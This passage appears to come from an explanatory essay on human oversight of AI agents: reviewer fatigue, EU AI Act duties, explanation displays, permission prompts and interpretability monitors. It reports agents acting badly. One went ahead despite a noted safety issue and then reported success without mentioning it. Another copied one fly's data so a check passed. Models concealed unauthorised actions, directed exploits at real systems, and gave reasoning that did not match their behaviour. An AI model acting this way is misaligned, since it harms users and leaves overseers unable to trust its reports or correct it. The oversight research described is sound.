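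The argument is plausible, but it rests on a survey of possible benefits and harms, without measurements of how often the harms occur. The paper is also unclear about where full autonomy begins. Under its table of levels, any agent that writes and runs new code is fully autonomous, which would cover all five of Ruth's coding agents. The text limits the term to systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a sandbox. The narrower definition is easier to defend, but it makes the proposal rather similar to the case for hard limits.

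Chatila recommends keeping agents in silos, each with one task or subject, and experience with an AI shopkeeper suggests why this is sensible. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let Claude run a vending machine in its office, and Claude lost money. An improved version did much better there. But when the Wall Street Journal tried that version in its own offices, it ordered live fish, gave away a games console and lost more than $1,000. If one of Ruth's agents has bought stationery well for a year, that is only a weak reason to let it negotiate the office lease.

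Delegating less can also mean doing the last step yourself. Ruth's email agents could sort job applications and draft replies while she decides whom to reject. She would save less time, but she would see each rejection before it was sent.

### Helping people to oversee what remains

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list remedies for the oversight that people still have to do, including some that keep reviewers thinking while they decide. For example, Tom could write down which headsets he would buy before he sees the agent's choice. This protects him from anchoring, the tendency to agree with a suggestion because it came first. It also leaves a record that others can check later. If each note takes a minute, writing one for 20 large orders a week would take 20 minutes. Writing one for all 5,000 of the agents' actions would take 83 hours, so someone has to choose which decisions need one.

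In batch review, the agent finishes a sensible unit of work and then shows all the changes together, so the reviewer is interrupted less often and can compare related actions. The professor might have noticed from a list of the week's refusals, sorted by sender, that his agent kept turning students away. But to prevent the harm, the agent would have had to hold the refusals until he read the list.

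Employers can also test whether reviewers are paying attention. If Tom used to spend 40 seconds on each order and now spends four, but approves just as many, he has probably stopped reading. If he disagrees with the agent less often than before, he may be paying less attention, or the agent may have improved. To help tell which, his employer can plant mistakes in the agent's proposals, with a safeguard so that none of them goes through, and count how many Tom catches. When he misses too many, he gets a break, a different task or more training. Employers can test agents in a similar way, for instance by asking one to summarise a deleted file and seeing whether it reports that it can't.

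Measuring attention well requires many planted errors. If Tom catches seven out of ten, his true rate could easily be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to manipulate it. For example, if Tom knows that the software times him, he can leave an order open while he gets coffee.

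Breaks and rotation deal with fatigue, while regular practice without AI preserves skill. Each of Ruth's programmers might build one feature a month by hand, so that somebody at the company still understands the code well enough to judge it. The programmer who needs the code by Friday should not be the one who approves it, because she gains from saying yes. For the same reason, Tom's bonus should not depend on how many orders he processes. These remedies have the advantage of not relying on people to notice their own fatigue. They are harder to apply in a small company, where the only person with nothing to gain from an approval may also be the only one who can't read the code.

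Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation and on how people use computers. Mitchell and colleagues call for studies of how well the ideas work with agents.

Passi and Singh divide the duties between builders and deployers. A builder could let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it, and could show experts the detailed record and novices a simple alert. A deployer should state who may halt an agent, cancel its access or demand that it redo the work, and should make oversight part of someone's job and set aside time for it. Tom would then have an hour a day to review orders, a copy of the agents' objectives and the right to refuse an order without asking Ruth. Passi and Singh also want deployers to insist on access to the relevant logs and on independent review before they adopt an agent. Ruth probably couldn't get such terms from a large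 AI company, though a hospital chain might.

### What European law asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

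Deployers also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

None of this applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that technical standards and national arrangements were late. It also softened the duty on companies, which previously had to ensure that staff know enough about AI and now only have to take measures to support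 this.

Many agents may never come under these rules. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. If Ruth's company were in the EU, her purchasing agents would probably fall outside the rules, but her email agents might be covered because they deal with job applicants and the high-risk list includes recruitment. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so Ruth might take them on by telling a general-purpose email agent to filter applications. The Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in a guide by the German engineering association VDE, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone with twelve agents running her household would have no duty under Article 26 to oversee them.

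Legal scholars doubt that the usual emergency controls will be enough. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that someone must specify in advance which events should trigger a kill switch, which is often impossible when an agent acts on its own in new situations. This is a good objection to automatic switches. A person with a stop button doesn't need a list of triggers, but does have to notice the problem in time.

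Rollbacks need a safe state to return to, and some actions can't be undone. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do harm. If Ruth halts her booking agent after it has cancelled her old flight but before it has bought the new one, she has no flight. Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 naively assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse its actions.

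They also find a gap between the duties of providers and deployers. A provider must either build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to carry out those the provider specifies. *Automation bias in the AI Act* raises a related concern, that the focus on providers leaves out how design and context affect automation bias, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. Even if Tom knew all about automation bias, he would still have only four seconds for each order. Chatila is more optimistic and considers the Act robust enough for agents because its requirements, which include safeguards that only designers can build, are fairly modest.

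### Will people, tools or models improve?

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will get used to agents the way they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adapt, and point to users who already report trouble staying attentive. But these reports are poor evidence that people won't adapt, because users would report the same trouble during a temporary adjustment.

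Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better tools to solve the problem, since batch review is itself a tool. But they argue that an explanation is useful only to someone with the attention to read it critically, and that a bad one can make people trust an agent more than they should. A better screen also can't give Tom a free hour or the authority to refuse an order.

The most ambitious reply is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at aligning models with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated alignment good enough for that. They add that training models on tired people's preferences could make the problem worse, but this depends on the feedback loop they conjecture. Their better point is that people want conflicting things. Ruth wants to fill a job quickly, the applicants want a fair hearing and Tom wants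 fewer complaints. An agent that serves one of them perfectly may fail the others, and somebody has to notice and decide what to do.

People may also dislike the remedies. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users like systems less when they are designed to reduce overreliance. Passi and Singh note that companies market agents as low-friction, while oversight requires friction in the right places. A developer who adds that friction may therefore lose customers to competitors who don't.

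Friction also costs money. If Tom spends ten minutes checking each of 20 orders a week and his time is worth $30 an hour, the checks cost $5,200 a year. To cover that, they would have to prevent nine mistakes a year as expensive as the $600 headsets. Two-minute checks would cost $1,040 and have to prevent only two, if Tom could still catch the mistakes in that time. This calculation is harder for job applications, because much of the harm from a mistake falls on the people Ruth turns away.

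## Whether explanations help people correct an agent

Tom might manage with two minutes for each order if the purchasing agent explained its choices. It could list the offers it compared, its reason for picking one, and anything it could not find out. Supporters of inspectable objectives expect such information to make agents easier to correct. Researchers have tested this, first with statistical models and robots and more recently with AI agents, with mixed results.

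An explanation helps Tom control the agent only if he then approves more of the good orders or stops more of the bad ones, without getting worse at the other. Feeling better informed isn't enough. He can also make more correct decisions overall while stopping fewer bad orders. Suppose the agent proposes 100 orders, of which 10 are bad. Without explanations, Tom approves 82 of the good ones and stops five of the bad ones, so he is right 87 times. With explanations, every order sounds sensible and he approves all 100. He is now right 90 times, but he stops none of the bad orders. If each good order he refuses costs $10 in delay and each bad one he approves costs $600, the cost of his mistakes rises from $3,080 to $6,000.

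### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. In the first, which had 1,250 participants, the model used either two facts about each apartment (its size and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw the formula, and others saw only the price it produced. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference between these groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

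For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the predictions, so they understood the model better. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the prices from the eight-fact model. This mattered because, on ordinary apartments, people would on average have done better by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

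The last two apartments were odd. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. Anyone who saw the formula could have worked this out, yet people who saw it corrected the inflated prediction less than people who didn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.

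The researchers suspect that information overload may have kept people studying the formula from noticing how strange the apartment was. Two later results support this. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. These results give some support to the idea that Tom should write down his own choice before he sees the agent's, although the first relies on a comparison between separate experiments.

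The participants were members of the public who were paid a few dollars to work online, judging one number at a time. Tom knows more about his office than they knew about Manhattan property, but an agent's work is much harder to follow than a formula with two terms.

### Watching a robot's priorities

The robot study by Wortham and colleagues is more encouraging about explanations, at least as a way to improve understanding. Their small robot searched a pen for people, following a plan with six priorities, such as avoiding obstacles and protecting its motors. In one experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, and in another, 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself. About half the people in each experiment could also see a screen that showed the plan and highlighted each priority when it became active.

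Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who didn't know who had seen the plan scored the answers from 0 to 6. With the plan, the average score rose from 1.86 to 3.39 for the video and from 1.89 to 3.52 for the live robot. These gains were large, given that nobody had explained the display to the viewers, but many people who had seen the plan still misunderstood the robot. One participant with a technical degree wondered if the robot was about to throw something into a bucket.

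People did not reliably judge how much they had understood. At the science centre, the share who said they understood the robot's objective rose from 50% to 89% with the plan. Among those who watched the video, scores rose almost as much, but the share who said they understood hardly changed.

Nobody in either experiment could steer the robot, and the study didn't measure whether people felt in control. The evidence on this comes from a 2024 pilot study with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Bryson, one of the researchers, reports in her slides that transparency increased people's understanding and made the robot seem less autonomous, which she describes as an increased sense of "human control". The abstract on the project's page, *Documentation for Experiments in Robot-Transparancy*, reports that people may rate the robot's agency higher when it displays its goals. These results are preliminary,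 and the two descriptions seem to conflict, though both could be true if people saw the robot as purposeful but under somebody's direction.

Even strong evidence that people feel more in control would not show that they have more control. Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, point out that people can report only the agency they perceive. Some buttons at pedestrian crossings and in lifts do nothing, but people who press them feel they have done something. Adenuga and Dodge also cite a study of social media in which users were more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked.

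The same caution applies to ratings of transparency. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people gave a household robot jobs such as setting the table. They rated the system as more transparent when they could see and edit its plan than when they couldn't see one. Some also compared the plan's steps with what they had meant and used the comparison to describe a step better. The display helped them change their instructions, which is closer to control than a high rating is.

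### Reading what an agent did

Ruth's agents give her far more to read than six priorities. Passi and Singh's example of 90 messages about presidents' birthplaces comes from a study of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent plans the work and directs four others that write code, run it, handle files and browse the web. The agents exchanged 7,230 words to answer one trivia question. Reading them would take half an hour at 240 words a minute. If each of Ruth's twelve agents did one such job a day, she would spend six hours a day reading.

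Even then, she might not find what she needed. Passi and Singh note that the relevant records are scattered among plans, tool calls and memory. Users often can't tell from them why an agent relaxed a constraint or treated another agent's answer as authoritative. Builders can easily display a scrolling log, but it does little to help anyone notice that an agent has kept a false result from one of its tools. Passi and Singh want builders to show people the few signs that would let them recognise a failure in time to do something about it.

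Ruth could ask another model to read the log for her. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the leading models were unreliable at finding and diagnosing failures in such logs. Newer models may do better. But the paper also notes that most tools for analysing agents' logs are for developers who want to know why an agent failed, not for users who want to know how it reached a decision.

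In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured which of an agent's mistakes people catch. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, each person gave the agent three jobs at once. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical problems, people and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, along with five of ten searches for tuna appetisers and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official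 website but decided to trust it anyway.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a written summary with links to the evidence. The third listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, such as that the family would bring no guests to the museum. People judged finished answers, some of them wrong:

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
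|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People judged different answers with each display, so differences between the answers may explain some of the gap. But the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart worked poorly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent visited sensible websites in a sensible order without showing that it misread one of them. Other participants were reassured just by seeing that there was evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite similar findings that people took a chatbot's fluent writing or use of citations as a sign of accuracy.

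For the last study, the researchers improved the list and linked each item to the relevant part of the full record. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant something contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

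People gave the correct verdict 77% of the time with the new display (37 of 48) and 73% with the original (35 of 48). The averages in the paper imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct verdicts came from right answers that people had rejected with the original. People took an average of 230 seconds to catch an error with the new display, down from 271. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

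So the new display may have saved some time, but it didn't help people catch more errors, and it seems to have made them more confident when they were wrong. The study was too small to settle the matter. The effect on accuracy could plausibly be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the time saved could be due to chance. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

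The comparison with Tom is discouraging, because he has two minutes for each order and other work to do. These participants knew their job was to look for errors and spent nearly four minutes on each answer, but still missed almost half of the wrong ones. They often checked whatever was easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and overlooked a mistake elsewhere.

### Whether the explanation is true

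The participant whose pizza order went wrong had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but there were only two. Making the log clearer would not have corrected the error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues deliberately built this weakness into their own displays, which showed participants a green tick when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement.

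An agent's chain of thought can omit the fact that makes an action harmful. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, using pairs of tasks that differed only in a fact about a person that made the action harmful in one of them. When the agents acted without reasoning first, 98.8% of the harmful runs contained no mention of that fact before the agent confirmed the action, so someone reading along would have seen no warning.

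Reasoning often revealed the problem but did not reliably prevent the harm. Agents that reasoned first judged that they should stop in 90–97% of the harmful tasks, compared with 9–15% of the harmless ones, yet they often confirmed the harmful action. One agent noted a potential safety issue, went ahead, and then reported success without telling the user about the issue. Its chain of thought was more useful than its final report, but could have prevented the harm only if someone had read it before the agent acted.

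Traces can also mislead people about which information an agent used. Agents judged that they should stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the crucial fact was on the page in front of them, but in only 2–14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier. If Ruth saw in the trace that the agent had opened the email, she might reasonably assume that it had taken the contents into account.

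A chain of thought can also give a reason that had nothing to do with the action. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models' reasoning did not reflect what drove their behaviour. If one of Ruth's agents writes that it chose a supplier for its fast delivery, she can check this with a trial order, just as she can check the agent's objective. A trial order takes longer than reading the explanation, so she would use one only for decisions that matter.

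Chains of thought may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that he and his colleagues at Anthropic are increasingly concerned that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. They found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This leaves readers with less reasoning to check, even if the models aren't hiding anything.

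Developers could make this worse by penalising models for what they write in their chain of thought. If a model loses reward for mentioning a shortcut but not for taking one, training favours taking shortcuts without mentioning them. The chain of thought would then look better while the behaviour stayed the same or got worse.

### Looking inside the model

If an agent's own account is unreliable, people can try to examine the model directly through interpretability research, which studies the computation inside a model. Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to explain that computation completely by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

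Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a tool meant to show which concepts a model is using partway through its work. A language model processes text in many layers, each representing the text as long lists of numbers. The lens estimates how small changes to the numbers in a middle layer would affect later computation, averages these estimates over many texts, and uses the result to translate the numbers into words. If the model is working out the capital of the country where a painter was born, the lens might show the country's name even though the model never writes it.

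Some texts produce very noisy estimates, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the method that sorts the model's internal states into groups, makes a separate estimate for each, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They present this as an early, informal finding.

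With a tool like this, Ruth might find that her purchasing agent was representing price while it wrote about delivery. That would be a reason for suspicion, but not proof, since a buyer can think about price without basing the decision on it. If the developer kept the model's internals private, she would have to rely on the developer to run the tool and then either tell her the result or act on it.

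According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors on models in use that are built on tools for turning a model's internal activity into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team also helps investigate incidents. Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and they may not be able to tell from its outputs alone.

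### Explanations that lead to a correction

Understanding an agent doesn't give people control unless they also have some way to change it. Several participants in the last Magentic-UI study asked to edit the list of requirements and assumptions and have the agent redo the work accordingly. Adenuga and Dodge regard an explanation as one possible first step towards agency, and suggest pairing it with controls, especially for people who learn by tinkering. They ask why a system should explain itself to someone who has no satisfactory way to respond.

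*From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool for both understanding and correcting a coding agent's work. It draws the work as a branching diagram, and the user can return to an earlier point and start a new branch with different instructions. In one example, an agent was supposed to turn a technical comparison into a web page. The user saw three errors marked in red and realised that the agent had finished the research but failed to produce the page. He could fix this by giving it permission to write files, so that each task could save its results directly. In another example, a user started a new branch to remind the agent to settle the details of a design before building it.

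*XAgen* (2025) reports similar benefits from a tool for systems of several agents. In a study with eight users, the tool helped people locate failures, trace them to a particular agent or step, and improve the set-up. This small study and the VibeTrace examples don't show how many more errors people would correct across a wide range of work. Software can also help by flagging a command that fails, but no command failed when the agent guessed the child's price at the aquarium.

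The evidence favours brief explanations that arrive before the action, that people can check against a source other than the agent, and that offer a way to change the action. For the headsets, Tom would need a line saying that the agent had assumed returns didn't matter, a link to the seller's terms, and a button to require returns and search again, but not a history of the agent's search. The order would wait until he had decided, which he could do in well under two minutes.

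But somebody has to choose what goes into a short explanation. If the agent never considers returns, it won't list them as an assumption, and the screen will still look complete. Some participants in the Magentic-UI study worried about this when they saw few assumptions or none. People who know the work can help by deciding in advance what the agent must always show, as the fly researcher did with his plot of the two legs. Ruth now knows to ask about return terms, so she could require the agent to show them for every large order.

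She could then plant errors in the agent's proposals to find out whether Tom catches more of them with the new screen than with the old one. She would need about 90 planted errors with each screen to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 55% to 75% in the share he catches. At one a week, the test would last more than three years, and by then she would probably have replaced the agent. A developer with thousands of customers could run the same test in days.

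## Whether people notice and stop harmful actions in time

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2026, using the permission prompts in which Claude Code asks a user to approve a single action. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The company recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran either way.

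Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the harmful command they were shown. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier, which judges an action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Requiring somebody to click "approve" may therefore give users very little protection if it is their only safeguard against a harmful command.

### What the planted commands show

The testers seem to have got worse as they went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, but that explains only a small part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. If the testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would have refused about 179 commands instead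 of 143. More breaks would not have helped them catch many of the rest, unless they had arrived with a habit, formed in earlier work, of approving commands.

The drop was also measured between different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who approved without reading would have gotten through prompts faster, so they may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt before the command appeared.

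People may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, on code that wasn't theirs, and had nothing to lose if the command ran. A programmer who saw the same command aimed at her own company's database might well stop it. This also weakens the comparison with the classifier, whose performance wouldn't drop for these reasons. On the other hand, the command was plainly dangerous, which made it easier to catch than a real agent's harmful commands, which often look like sensible steps in the job. So Ruth's programmers might catch more or fewer than 13.6% of bad commands. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

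The classifier missed 116 commands, and people refused six of them, so together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too. Such a small gain gives Ruth little reason to have Tom click through everything the classifier has allowed.

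People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where 34 participants who reviewed actions one at a time each saw seven that went beyond the agent's authority. They refused 60% of these, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. The two studies used different actions and people, so the gap has no single explanation, but someone who sees seven bad actions has more reason to keep checking than someone who sees one among dozens of good ones.

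The experiment also found that people did worse when they wrote permission rules in advance, contrary to what supporters of hard limits might hope. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach than those who judged each action as it came up. Only 16 wrote rules, so the true gap could easily be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. Ruth might likewise struggle to write statements of scope as complete as the ones that helped in Yang and colleagues' tests.

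### Approvals in everyday use

In ordinary work, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because most commands are safe and an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. The planted commands are better evidence, since approving one was always a mistake.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more closely than requests to take individual actions, perhaps because plans come up less often and are written in ordinary language. But people can also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, and few people have a preference about how an agent does routine things such as listing the files in a folder. The figure does at least show that the same users don't approve everything.

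Many dangerous commands never reach a person at all. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Many of these rules cover a program such as Python, which can run whatever code the agent writes, so they allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. (Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so that commands can't use them to skip the classifier.)

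*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak review by the user had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking permission, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, and a few cases involved both. For example, a prompt might ask for permission to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file, and the prompt doesn't show the contents, so even a careful user can't tell from the prompt what the command will do.

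These reports can't show how often prompts prevent damage, because people don't report the cases where a prompt saved their files. They suggest that inattention is only part of the problem. Users who have switched off the prompts can't refuse an action, and users who see only a command they can't understand have no good reason to refuse it.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of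 the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in each mode overall. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. About six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would then involve serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. If the systems flagged 100 of each, the figures would be six and two. Auto mode lets agents work longer without stopping, so its sessions may well contain more for the systems to flag. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the numbers needed to tell which mode leads to serious harm more often.

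Users also choose which mode to work in. If many of them follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, the most dangerous work happens under manual approval, and more harm will occur there even if they review it well. Some manual sessions may also have included commands that users had approved in advance through their own rules. A fair test would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes.

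The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode is safer, but better evidence that manual approval lets some serious harm through, as happened in these sessions.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Someone who has stopped approving each action can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study behind Digital Watch's report, measured how often Claude Code users did without approvals and how often they interrupted. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted,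 and typically takes about 45 seconds.

Anthropic thinks users change strategy as they learn where their attention is useful. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

Users may instead have grown tired of approving actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving" rather than growing trust. The rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out, because interruptions could rise without anyone becoming more watchful. Users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to correct it, while those who approve every action can refuse one. For example, imagine that users, however experienced, interrupted 1% of turns when they approved each action and 21% when they didn't.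 If turns were spread evenly across sessions, an increase in automatic approval from 20% to 40% of sessions would raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns. These rates are invented and extreme, but a smaller difference would still account for part of the rise.

People's reasons for interrupting also don't show whether they stop harmful actions in time. The most common reason, behind 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the study didn't measure how many did, or how many harmful actions nobody interrupted.

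Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. Claude Code also required approvals by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the settings. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it. Ruth can run her coding agents' work before a customer sees it, but she has no similar way to test a letter to a job applicant.

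Both readings could be true of the same programmer, who might stop reading prompts but get better at noticing when a job is going wrong. She might not notice that she has stopped reading, though. In interviews with 12 people about their everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that they could describe times when they had checked less carefully but didn't always recognise this as it happened. So if Ruth asks Tom whether he still reads every order, he may honestly say yes even if he no longer does.

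Agents also stop themselves. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confidently wrong.

### How developers check the work

Usage data can't show what people look at, so researchers have asked them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, most of whom used agents for work every day. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning of their own accord. They tended to notice trouble indirectly, for instance when a job took unusually long. One developer found that an agent that had gone off course didn't recover when given the right information, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

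The developers had a sensible reason for not watching the agents work. They broke large jobs into small pieces that an agent finished quickly, and put much of their effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards. But several found the agent's code hard to review because they hadn't written it, and when they asked for a correction, they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. If a developer needs 20 minutes to read a change and asks for three corrections, reading it once and rereading it after each correction takes 80 minutes.

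So the developers took shortcuts. Besides relying on plans and passing tests, they skimmed the agent's work for anything odd and tended to trust it in areas they didn't know. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it after reading every line. The developer said the lines "looked legit" and added, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

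This is a sign of automation bias, and it is worrying because people rely on the agent most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can easily miss the same problem. Such deference also occurs outside programming. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) cites a study in which managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it.

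Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. This seems fair, since nobody has time to check everything, and the developers took more care when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype built only for a demonstration. But shortcuts can fail without anyone noticing, because tests still pass when they don't cover a fault.

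The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers had generous budgets and gave their agents fairly small tasks. People now leave agents running for hours, so a quick look at the end has to cover far more work.

### A passing result

Passi and Singh observed a fruit-fly analysis that passed a test when it shouldn't have. The numbers were right, but the method was wrong because the agent had picked a fly with a lot of tracking data and copied its figures for the others.

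This was a test task, so the biologists already knew the correct answer. In real research they wouldn't, and there would be no numerical check like the one the agent passed. Suppose a group of flies walks at an average of 12 millimetres a second, and the agent's chosen fly walks at 12.1. Using that one fly's speed barely changes the result. But if the chosen fly in the next group walks at 9 while the average is still 12, the result is wrong by a quarter, and nothing in the output file would look unusual.

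The team caught the mistake by examining the agent's outputs and logs after running it, before anyone relied on the result. They had not watched the agent work. A review afterwards can still prevent harm if people wait for it before relying on the result.

An obvious failure would have been easier to catch. Passi and Singh explain that when an agent stops after 80% of a task, users have to work out whether the rest is routine tidying up or a sign that the agent misunderstood something earlier. This is tiresome, but it makes them check the work. The proxy fly gave them no reason to check, and neither would the mistake that puts every label off by one frame, since the code runs without an error message.

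### Nine seconds

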